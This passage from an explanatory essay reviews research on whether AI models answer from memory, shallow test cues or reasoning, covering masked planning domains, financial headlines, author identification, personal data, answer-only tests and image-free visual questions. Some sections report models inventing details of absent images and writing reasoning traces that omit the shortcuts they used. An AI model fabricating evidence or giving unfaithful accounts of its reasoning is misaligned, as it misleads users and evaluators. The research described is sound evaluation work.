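| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing would score practically zero on this test, and some valid plans have more than 200 steps. Gemini's result is therefore much better evidence of general reasoning than a retention of 0.94 on photographs would be.

However, each planning prompt states every rule of the domain, so the model needs no stored knowledge about blocks or trucks. A street photograph doesn't come with a list of the countries that use yellow plates. For a comparable test of geolocation, researchers could invent several countries, describe their plates and roadside posts in the prompt, and ask which country a picture fits. Success would show that the model can reason from facts it is given, but not how much its answers about real streets depend on facts it has stored.

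Masking also fails if the model recognizes the hidden domain. In its reasoning traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone and never identified the other four. One it recognized was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Any success in the recognized domains could be partly due to similar tasks in the training data.

When random strings replaced the ordinary words, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognized (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it didn't (134, down from 141), so there is no sign that recognition helped. Corrêa and colleagues cite the small loss in the unrecognized domains as evidence that Gemini's ability goes beyond recalling a domain. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since Gemini solved four more tasks with random strings than with ordinary words in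 one recognized domain. A model might also recognize a domain without mentioning it in its trace.

Recognition can even cause failure. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model trained on planning tasks with ordinary words and then tested on disguised Blocksworld. It scored 0% because it tended to ignore the new words and answer with the original puzzle's actions. The researchers' most generous reading is that the model had linked the disguised puzzle to the original, but that link did not help it write a valid plan.

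### Company names and share prices

Finance researchers hide company names to rule out memory. They test whether a model could have made money from past news by giving it old headlines, but the model may have learned in training what happened to the shares afterwards. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) calls this look-ahead bias. It gives the example of a neutral headline announcing that Google will report its quarterly earnings the next day. A model that has memorized the poor earnings may label the headline as bad news.

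Glasserman and Lin replaced company names with "Blahblahblah" in headlines from 2015 to 2021, asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad news, and simulated trades based on its answers. If the model had been profiting from remembered share prices, hiding the names should have lowered the simulated returns, but returns rose, especially for large companies. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the model's general knowledge of the companies interfered with its reading of the headlines, and that this did more harm than any remembered prices did good. So even when a model's score holds up after masking, memory may have strongly affected its unmasked answers, sometimes for the worse.

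Hiding a name can also remove real evidence. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs are a sign of deeper trouble at a retailer near bankruptcy, but they may be a sign of careful management at a profitable technology company. Masking the name and the number makes the two announcements identical.

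To separate this loss from the removal of memory, Wu and colleagues used transcripts of company conference calls held after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. GPT-4o-mini used each transcript to estimate how likely the company was to have its credit rating downgraded in the next twelve months. Estimates from the original transcripts predicted actual downgrades better than estimates from the masked ones. The model could not have memorized downgrades that happened after its cutoff, so the difference is most likely due to evidence lost in masking.

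The same comparison can estimate how much memory contributes. Suppose masking lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points on texts from before the cutoff and by 8 points on later texts. If the two sets of texts are otherwise alike, lost evidence accounts for 8 points in both periods, and the extra 4 points before the cutoff come from memory of the outcomes. In a more formal version of this test, Wu and colleagues checked whether the model's estimates predicted downgrades better before the cutoff than after it. They found no significant difference, with or without masking.

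They also restored one kind of information at a time. Restoring numbers and the names of companies and people recovered much more of the lost accuracy than restoring places did. About 40% of the loss came from the model no longer citing the same evidence, and the rest came from it citing the same passage but judging the risk differently without the context. When accuracy falls after names are hidden, the model may therefore have memorized the outcome, known something useful about the company, or lost the context it needed to tell what a sentence implied.

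Masked financial texts often remain identifiable as well. Glasserman and Lin noticed that a headline about a new iPhone would still reveal Apple, so they replaced product names too. Yet one of their masked examples mentions *Halo Infinite*, a Microsoft video game. Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, describe an earnings call from the chip maker AMD with the names of the company and its executives removed. They report that many language models can still identify AMD from an investor event, its date and its city, which are distinctive only in combination. The model then uses reasoning to work out which company is speaking, and can then recall from memory what happened to that company.

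Greve and Sablica swapped details such as dates and cities between transcripts, which made it much harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the companies. Their method assumes that people can't be identified by how they speak or write, and Greve and Sablica consider the risk of such identification negligible for their purpose.

### Naming an unnamed author

That risk is no longer negligible for some writers. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series and asked who had written it. Claude named her as the most likely author, she reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. ChatGPT's guess was the political writer Matt Yglesias, and Gemini's was the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper had turned off the memory feature and used a private session. She got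 the same result through Anthropic's programming interface, and so did a friend on his own computer.

She then tried texts that were less like her published work:

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
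| College application essay from 15 years earlier | Piper | Piper | not reported |

Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version, had attributed the film review to another writer a week earlier. The college essay needed a longer prompt because Claude did not readily identify a student. Piper concedes that the essay's subject, competitive debating, may have revealed her identity.

Claude could not identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, but its wrong answers were often close. Given messages that one friend had written in a private chat group, it named two other members of the group, one of them Piper herself. She suggests that friends pick up each other's writing habits.

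Piper writes that the models' explanations were often "absolute nonsense". Claude justified one answer by saying that effective altruists, a group Piper is associated with, famously love the film she had reviewed. She doubts that they do. She thinks the models detect small habits in the prose and make up the reasons afterwards, so these explanations are poor evidence of how Claude identified her.

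None of the texts was public, so Claude could hardly have recognized the passages themselves. It seems to have recognized the author by matching a new text to what it had learned about her from her published work. Its failure with friends who publish little supports this explanation. Success with the name hidden and the evidence left in is ordinarily a sign of reasoning when the text contains all the facts the solver needs, as the planning puzzles do. Piper's draft doesn't describe how she writes, so if this explanation is right, Claude had to supply that from memory, however much reasoning it did with it.

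A reader suggested a different explanation in the article's comments. Piper regularly gives new models this test, and if the training data included accounts of her doing so, Claude may treat her as a likely answer whenever someone asks it to name an author. In her prompt for the film review, she even told Claude that the passage was part of a series of such tests. This expectation could change Claude's answer. Suppose the style of a passage is 200 times as typical of Piper as of everyone else Claude might name. If Claude starts with odds of 1 to 100 that she is the author, it ends with odds of 2 to 1 in her favor, but if it starts with 1 to 10,000, it ends with 1 to 50 and will probably name someone else. To test this explanation, someone would have to give Claude the same prompt with passages by many other essayists and count how often it wrongly answered "Kelsey Piper".

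Another reader repeated the test with Piper's text and at first got other names, mostly those of writers he had listed in his account settings. After he deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time. This makes an error on Piper's side less likely, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the right answer was still Piper.

A test by a much less known writer does more to answer this question. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens gave Claude a new description of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which he thinks he had published at most a few passing comments. Claude reliably named him. The prompt told Claude that it had identified him before from his published writing, but this introduction alone was not enough for Claude to name him. Others who tried the test on themselves had mixed results. One reported four successes and four failures, and thought the successes were due more to subject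 matter than to style.

All of this evidence is anecdotal, since the writers chose their own passages, ran few trials, and had no fixed set of comparison texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability on a large scale in *Frontier models need only one text*. Their main collection contains 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for a 2020 machine learning conference, and neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names ever became public. Without web access or a list of candidates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews and Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%. The models could not have reached these scores by repeatedly guessing a few names, because the average reviewer wrote fewer than five of the reviews.

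Desai and colleagues also asked the models how well they knew each writer, showing them only the name. Opus 5.5 identified the author of 92% of short stories and novel excerpts by writers it said it knew well, and none of the 91 pieces by writers it said it did not know. This fits Piper's experience with her friends. Models are also more likely to guess writers they know well, so the pattern alone does not separate knowledge of a style from a tendency to name familiar people. But Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers.

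More reasoning helped mainly where the model's stored knowledge was weak. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from lowest to highest barely changed its accuracy for Reddit users it rated as very familiar, from 88% to 89%. For those it rated as slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. Desai and colleagues compare this to the improvement in recall that Gekhman and colleagues found.

### Personal data without the surface cues

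Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take an inference for a memory. A model that produces someone's real email address may have guessed it rather than memorized it in training. Anyone who knows that Jane Smith uses Gmail might try jane.smith@gmail.com.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt. They divide the length of the longest string that the prompt and the answer share by the length of the answer:

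c = (longest shared string) / (length of the answer)

If a prompt contains a fax number whose first nine digits match those of a ten-digit phone number, c is 0.9 for the phone number, and the model has to supply only the last digit. Luo and colleagues count successes only among cases where c is below a chosen limit. As in the name cloze, a correct answer counts as evidence of memory only if the prompt does not already give it away.

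The researchers applied the measure to three multilingual models whose training data is public, using names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. When the largest model received the text that had preceded each email address in training, it completed 527 addresses correctly, or about 1%. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. The success rate was close to zero for addresses with an overlap below 0.5. Correct phone numbers appeared only when the researchers allowed very high overlap, and in many of these cases the prompt already contained most of the digits.

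When the prompt gave a person's name and asked for their email address, about 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the name in a standard way. Eight statistical methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data did little better than chance on texts containing email addresses.

High overlap does not rule out memory, since a model may have memorized an address that was also easy to guess. Addresses and phone numbers that were not in the training data are better evidence, because the models could not have memorized them. The models could still reconstruct some of these when the overlap was high.

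The result may not apply to current systems. The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Luo and colleagues examined only its outputs. They also looked at details that may appear only once or a few times in the training data. By contrast, GPT-4 scored near-perfectly on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, a book with thousands of copies and excerpts online, and no surface cue in the passages explains that score.

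## Guessing from the test and working out what was hidden

A model can also answer correctly without remembering the item or seeing the evidence. Suppose an online quiz asks which of four countries a street photograph shows, but the photograph fails to load. A player who has noticed that the answer is nearly always in Europe can pick the only European country on the list. If the question mentions "the canal behind the bakery", a player can also work out that the photograph probably shows the Netherlands. Picking the European country relies on a pattern in this quiz and would fail in a quiz with a different pattern. A player who uses the canal is working out part of what the photograph showed, which takes reasoning and some knowledge of where canals are common.

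Researchers use *partial-input tests* to look for both guessing from the test and working out what was hidden. They withhold a whole part of the input, such as the question, the picture or one of two sentences, and count how many answers the model still gets right. This is an extreme form of cue masking, since the withheld part should be necessary for the answer.

### What a partial-input score can show

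Much of the early work used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The crowdworkers who wrote hypotheses for SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, had habits that gave some labels away, such as using particular words to contradict a premise. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the usual test for such habits. Researchers delete the premises from the training and test examples, train a new model on the hypotheses alone, and measure its accuracy. Their hypothesis-only model labelled 70.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 88.3% for a model that read both sentences and about 33% for guessing among the three labels.

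Feng and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't clear a dataset. To demonstrate this, they built a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence. The two code words together determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
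| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so a single code word doesn't help predict the label. A model that reads both sentences can still label every pair correctly without understanding either of them.

Something similar happens in the real SNLI. When Feng and colleagues also gave their hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, and it solved 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because people near a camera in the training examples were usually smiling.

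The same caution applies to photographs. If accuracy falls to chance when researchers blur the shop signs, the model was not necessarily reading the signs to work out the location. It may have learned that signs combined with a certain camera angle mean the Netherlands, because one photographer took all the Dutch pictures.

High scores are also easy to misread. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on SNLI hypotheses alone, which reached 70% accuracy, and another on premises and hypotheses together, which reached 91%. To test whether the full model used the premise, they picked examples that a simple model could label correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from counts of words and short phrases. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was.

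In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a lush green field, so the right label is "contradiction". In the new premise, she is riding the ox through the Sahara, so the right label is "entailment". A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

Srikanth and Rudinger edited 600 examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task. The full model got between 75% and 90% right for every kind of label change except neutral to entailment, where it got 42%. A model that only counted words and phrases scored 16% on the edited SNLI pairs and 24% on the others, so the edits had not just added new giveaway words. The researchers conclude that a high partial-input score shows only that a model could ignore the context.

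This experimental evidence supports the objection to step 3 of the argument from residual accuracy. Researchers can test whether a model uses number plates even when it could answer without them by changing the plates to point to a different country, as Shi and colleagues did with the Australian flag, and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

### Answering without the question

In these older tests, researchers train a separate model to work from only part of the input. With large language models, they can keep the same model and leave part of the input out of the prompt, as in cue masking. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer choices from multiple-choice questions. They used three benchmarks, ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues). In 11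 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a program that always picks the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, with a score of 58.5%.

To test whether memorization was the explanation, the researchers showed models the question with the right answer repeated as all four choices, with four blank choices, or with no choices, and asked for the letter. Nothing in these prompts favors one letter, so a model could do well only if it had memorized the correct letters. In one case the models did slightly better than always choosing the most common letter, and in the others they did no better. However, a model that remembered that the answer was "trees", but not that it was (C), would fail this test and could still succeed when it saw the four choices.

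The choices might also reveal the answer through their wording or through how they relate to each other. To separate these, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one choice at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted two choices, one of them right, scored 0.5, the chance of picking the right one from those two at random. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the choices together, so they seem to compare the choices, for example by noticing that three numbers are odd and one is even. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one choice at a time. People wrote that benchmark's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so an ending's style may reveal whether a person wrote it.

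T5-Large, an older and smaller model, scored 72.1% on HellaSwag after training on the answer choices alone, but on ARC it did hardly better than always picking the most common letter. A model can get many HellaSwag answers right by learning patterns in the wording. Success on ARC seems to need knowledge that the larger models acquired from their much more extensive training. So a model can depend on domain facts even when it answers without using the question.

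The remaining hypothesis was that models infer the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question that fitted the choices and then answer it. As a control, they replaced the model's question with an unrelated one from the test. In 11 of 12 cases, the model did better with its own question. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy with the model's own question was close to accuracy with the choices alone, but the two methods often got different questions right. Their average agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so inferring the question is probably only one of several things the models do.

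Balepur and colleagues then read 50 of LLaMA's correct answers on ARC. In 43 of them, one of the choices answered the question LLaMA had written. Of those 43 questions, 18 (42%) matched the original, meaning that both tested the same knowledge. None matched in a sample of 50 wrong answers. For example, one original question was about how logging companies that cut trees without replanting might affect people who need boards. LLaMA's question was about what will happen if demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low.

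### Newer models and their written reasoning

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. They kept ARC and MMLU but replaced HellaSwag with SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions. All the models scored well above chance from the choices alone. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing gives 25%.

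Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. With the question visible, reasoning improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (the paper also gives the figure as 27). With only the choices visible, it helped in 15. On ARC, reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 46.4% to 52.9%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's only from 43.3% to 44.4%. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its traces much longer but improved its accuracy only slightly. If the models had succeeded mainly through long chains of deduction, longer reasoning should have helped more.

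The traces still give some idea of how models might choose an answer. The researchers took 180 traces from ARC, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of Qwen3, including right and wrong answers. One researcher read the traces twice and sorted what the models did into five strategies. A second researcher labelled 20 traces independently and agreed 93% of the time.

| Strategy | Example |
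|---|---|
| Recalling a fact about a choice | Living things need energy to survive, which is true whatever the question was |
| Eliminating false choices | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Finding a pattern among the choices | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the missing question | It probably asks how to make sure results are reliable |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 looks like the "messiest" number |

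Only the last strategy bypasses the skills that the questions are meant to test. In one case, Gemini had to choose among a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question, which asked what best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. It correctly picked the engine, but because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

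Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers on ARC. Guessing the question predicted success only when the guess was accurate. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

This difference is less informative than it looks, because a model that guesses the right question will usually give the right answer. Matches would therefore be concentrated among the correct answers even if models rarely answered by guessing the question first. A model may also pick the answer first and then write a question to suit it. If it chooses "trees" from a list of oil, coal, trees and aluminum, "Which of these is renewable?" is an obvious question to write. A useful control would be to mark the right answer, ask people to guess the question, and see how often they match the original. The researchers also concede that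 they can't rule out leakage, in which the questions were in the models' training data. No guessed question repeated the original word for word, but a model can have memorized a question without reproducing its exact wording.

They ran three checks on whether the traces were informative:

- Models kept the same answer after writing out their reasoning far more often than chance would predict.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which choice the model had picked more than 90% of the time.
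- The researchers altered the choices in 42 questions, for example by repeating the right answer or replacing it with "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

None of these checks shows that the written strategy produced the answer. If a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, it may have reached that answer before writing anything. A trace that argues for (C) makes (C) easy to identify even if the argument didn't affect the model's answer. The altered choices are a better test, but a banana among scientific aims is much easier to notice than the subtle wording that might influence a model. The researchers treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

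### Reconstruction still needs stored facts

Suppose a model does infer the missing question. Its confidence in an answer *a*, given only the choices C, should then be

P(a | C) = Σ P(q | C) × P(a | q, C)

where the sum runs over every question *q* that might have been asked. In a trace about the list of oil, coal, trees and aluminum, the model considers that the question might ask for the renewable resource or for the metal. If it gives the renewable question a probability of 0.6 and the metal question 0.3, "trees" gets at least 0.6 and is the best guess.

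As with the roadside posts, weighing the probabilities is general reasoning, but the probabilities themselves depend on stored facts. Here, those facts are which questions tend to appear on school tests and which resources are renewable.

The same holds for a blurred shop sign. A model might reconstruct a Dutch word for "bakery" from the bread in the window, the length of the blurred word and the style of the street. This reconstruction may help the model use what is still visible and what it already knows, but it can't add evidence about the country because it comes entirely from those sources. If the model guessed that the word was Dutch because the street looked Dutch, counting the word as a further reason to answer "the Netherlands" would count the same evidence twice.

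### Questions about missing pictures

The partial-input test closest to the experiments on photographs is asking a question about a picture without showing the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos. They then asked the same questions without the images and didn't mention that anything was missing. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60 to 99% across individual benchmarks and was generally higher for medical ones.

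These percentages are plain retention, with no adjustment for guessing. If a model gets 40% of four-choice questions right without the image and 60% with it, the plain ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which suggests that two thirds of its success doesn't depend on the image. But guessing alone gives 25%, so the adjusted figure is (40 − 25)/(60 − 25), or 0.43. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, because its questions have yes-or-no answers. If a model gets 70% right with the image, random guessing without it would still give a plain ratio of 50/70, or 0.71.

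Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to make this correction for three models on three of the benchmarks. The table uses a floor of 20% for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), which have five choices, and 25% for MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), which has four. Each cell gives plain retention, then adjusted retention.

| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
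| GPT-5.1 | 0.71, 0.57 | 0.67, 0.52 | 0.63, 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47, 0.25 | 0.49, 0.31 | 0.55, 0.35 |

The adjusted figures are much lower but still well above zero, so the question text clearly helps. The same data contradict the study's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and gained about 37 points with them.

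Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because many medical questions describe the patient's symptoms and a doctor could answer some of them without the scan. But telling Gemini 3 Pro which benchmark it was answering also raised its accuracy without images. The benchmark's name contains no information about any particular patient, so the increase suggests that the model was using regularities in the benchmark or had seen leaked questions.

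A no-image test can also provide a better floor for a masking experiment. Suppose that, in the invented example, blurring part of the image lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%. Adjusted retention is 25/35, or 0.71, if the floor is the 25% expected from guessing, and 10/20, or 0.50, if the floor is the 40% that the model reaches without the image. The second figure is a better estimate of how much of the image's contribution survived the blurring. The difference should be smaller in experiments that ask an open-ended question about where someone took a photograph, because that question offers no answer choices and hardly any clues.

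It is harder to identify the individual questions that need an image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 77% of MicroVQA. Some of those correct answers were probably luck, since if three models guessed independently among five choices, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. Even with the images, the models did about as well as guessing on the 240 questions that remained, with GPT-5.1 getting 15.4% right. The procedure may have left a disproportionate share of questions whose text points to a wrong answer.

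### A text-only model on chest X-rays

The clearest case of success through regularities comes from a model that can't process images. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On a test set that the benchmark's developers had kept private, it outperformed all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

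The model had probably learned which answers tend to go with which questions. The radiologists presumably had no such training on this benchmark. The model is unlikely to have memorized the test questions, because they were private and the original Qwen model came out months before the benchmark. Such a small model is also unlikely to have outperformed the radiologists by reasoning from text alone.

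Some of what the model learned may be true outside the benchmark. For example, it may have learned that one lung condition is more common than another, which a doctor would also take into account. It may also have learned that a certain wording usually goes with the answer "no", which reflects how the benchmark was built. Both raise accuracy without the image, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Researchers could separate them by rewriting the questions and choices in a new style while keeping the medical content. Accuracy that came from the original wording should then disappear.

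### Invented images

Telling a model that the image is missing also changes its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to questions from three benchmarks, telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and the same in 2.

The researchers suggest that a model answering as if an image were present can use hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it is explicitly guessing. This is possible, but the comparison covered only one model, and the added instruction also asked the model to write a reason for its choice, so the prompts differed in more than one way. Still, the suggestion raises a problem for masking experiments on photographs. A white patch makes it obvious that something is missing, whereas a carefully filled gap does not, so the two could produce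 different residual accuracy even if they hide the same cue.

The models often described images that weren't there if the prompt didn't mention that they were missing. Asadi and colleagues call this a *mirage*. They wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images in 20 categories, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas license plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

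On the benchmarks, the models' traces often didn't mention the shortcuts they might have used. They described an image that would support the chosen answer, even when that answer was correct. By contrast, the traces that Balepur and colleagues (2025) studied contained explicit reasoning about how to guess, after a prompt that told the models the question was missing. Because a model may invent details of an image, a researcher who blurs the number plates and then finds "yellow plates" in a trace can't assume that the blurring failed. Other tests of whether traces are faithful add to this concern.

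In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this behavior inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the label from the model's internal activity while the image is present. To keep the probes from relying on the question's wording, they compared slightly different phrasings of the same question that led to different labels.

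On VQA-RAD, linear probes on the models' main internal representations were right 72 to 75% of the time, compared with 59 to 62% for a classifier given only the words of the responses. The gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks, and for Ovis on MedXpertQA it was about one percentage point. Probes that compared activity with and without the image reached 96 to 97% on VQA-RAD. But half of the labels depend on the model declining to answer without the image, so these probes may merely have detected the refusal.

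Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question text alone helps a model:

PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

If the logarithms are natural, reading the question multiplied Ovis's probability for the correct answer by about 3.3 on a typical MMMU-Pro question, but lowered it to 0.66 times its earlier value on VQA-RAD. The researchers suggest that models answer questions like those in MMMU-Pro directly from patterns in the text, while on VQA-RAD they form something like a false image internally and answer from that. They present this as a hypothesis, since their evidence is correlational and they did not alter the models' internal activity to see whether the answers changed. Even if they are right, a false image contains no information about the patient, so any correct answer based on it would still come from the question, the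 model's stored knowledge or luck.

Developers can make models decline such questions, which lowers residual accuracy without necessarily removing any knowledge. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found in *Detect Before You Leap* that 14 models answered as if they had relevant visual evidence in 57–75% of cases. A separate program that withholds the answer when the image doesn't fit the question reduced this to 7.5% without changing the models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead trained small sets of added weights, which lowered the rate from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped answering questions about blank images, but they sometimes still answered when given the wrong image from the same field, and they also declined some questions with valid images. If a model like this refuses to name the country in a masked photograph, the refusal counts as a failure, although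 the model may still be able to work out the answer.

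## Reasoning traces that name the cues

A reasoning trace seems to identify both the cue and the fact behind a single answer, which a residual accuracy figure doesn't. Suppose a model places the Dutch street in the Netherlands and writes out its reasoning about the plates and the bakery's sign. The trace contains two cues, the facts that make them informative, and the process of elimination that combines them. Someone who wanted to make the model unlearn the inference could collect the facts from a few thousand such traces and use them as a list of what to delete.

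That list is only as accurate as the traces. If a trace leaves out a cue that the model used, the list will be too short. If it includes a cue that didn't affect the answer, the list will contain facts that can be deleted without changing the answer. A *faithful trace*, which names what determined the answer, avoids both errors.

### Turning traces into data

Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, collected reasoning traces for 1,602 Google Street View images from 88 countries. They told each model to act as a competitive player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street view was taken. Before giving coordinates, the model had to describe its reasoning and any notable visual elements. Another model then tagged each trace with any of 12 categories, including signage, language, architecture, vegetation,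 vehicles, and lighting and shadows. The researchers compared the distance error of the guesses in each category.

GPT-4o's traces most often mentioned roads, urban layout, architecture and vegetation. For most categories, its error was close to its overall average. Signage and language were associated with better guesses by both people and models, while vegetation was common but harder to use.

A smaller average error in traces that mention signs does not show that the signs reduced it, because those traces may come from places that are easier to locate. Suppose a model is off by an average of 100 km in towns and 500 km in the countryside, whether or not it can see signs. If 80% of the traces that mention signs come from towns, their average error is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 500, or 180 km. If only 20% of the other traces come from towns, their average error is 420 km, and the 240 km difference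 is due entirely to the mix of towns and countryside.

Another problem is that the prompt asked for visual elements, so a model that follows it will mention some whether or not they affected its guess. Jay and colleagues themselves warn that traces are not always faithful and may omit elements the model used.

*Doxing via the Lens* draws a stronger conclusion from similar labels, treating them as proof that models use "clue-based reasoning", in which they pick out visual features and combine them with knowledge of the world. Three people read traces from models including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and judged that 98% of them followed this pattern. The paper also reports 97.7% agreement for GPT-4o as an automatic judge, but a judge that always answered yes would have matched the human verdicts 98% of the time.

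The label would be informative if traces looked different when the model had simply recognized the place than when it had used a visible cue. Suppose raters say yes to every trace in which a visible cue produced the answer, and to 97% of those in which the model recognized the place and added the cues afterwards. A yes is then only 1.03 times (1/0.97) as likely in the first case as in the second, so it is almost no evidence of which one occurred.

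The same study used o4-mini to sort the clues behind 596 answers from three models into 102 categories. Architectural styles, vegetation, number plate patterns and street-sign text were among the ten most common. The researchers conclude that the models often rely on privacy-sensitive clues. But they included only answers that named the right metropolitan area, so their counts have the same weakness as those of Shi and colleagues. The categories are also much broader than anything an engineer could delete, since "License Plate Patterns" alone covers hundreds of separate facts.

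Some evidence suggests that writing about clues affects the answer. The researchers told four models that don't normally reason at length, including GPT-4o, to analyze the visual clues first. Among photographs the models had already been willing to locate, the share placed within 564 metres rose by 4.91 percentage points on average. The models may have used the clues they listed. The gain could also come from the effect Gekhman and colleagues found, in which writing before an answer improves recall even if the text is meaningless.

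A label in a reasoning trace is good evidence that the model has the fact the label states, even if that fact played no part in the answer. For example, if a model with no access to a search engine writes that B is the registration code for Jakarta, it must be able to produce that fact from its weights.

### A beach with few features

Kelsey Piper gave o3 a photograph of a beach showing little besides sand, surf, sky and a kite. o3 correctly identified it as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Scott Alexander describes the case in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. When asked to explain its answer, o3 listed the tan sand, medium surf, sparse dunes, the kite's American-style design and the frequent winter cloud. It wrote, "Sand hue and grain size match many California state-park beaches."

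This explanation accounts for why o3 chose California but not why it chose Marina. If 50 Californian beaches fit the description equally well, each has a 2% probability based on the stated cues. o3 may have been lucky, used details that it didn't mention, or favored a beach that appears often in its training data. Some readers suspected that it had found the location in the file's metadata or traced Piper's internet address.

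Alexander tried to rule out such shortcuts. He took a screenshot of each picture to remove the metadata and flipped it horizontally. All but the first were personal photographs that were not online. He used a long prompt written by Piper, which includes a warning to o3 that it tends to imagine having checked satellite images.

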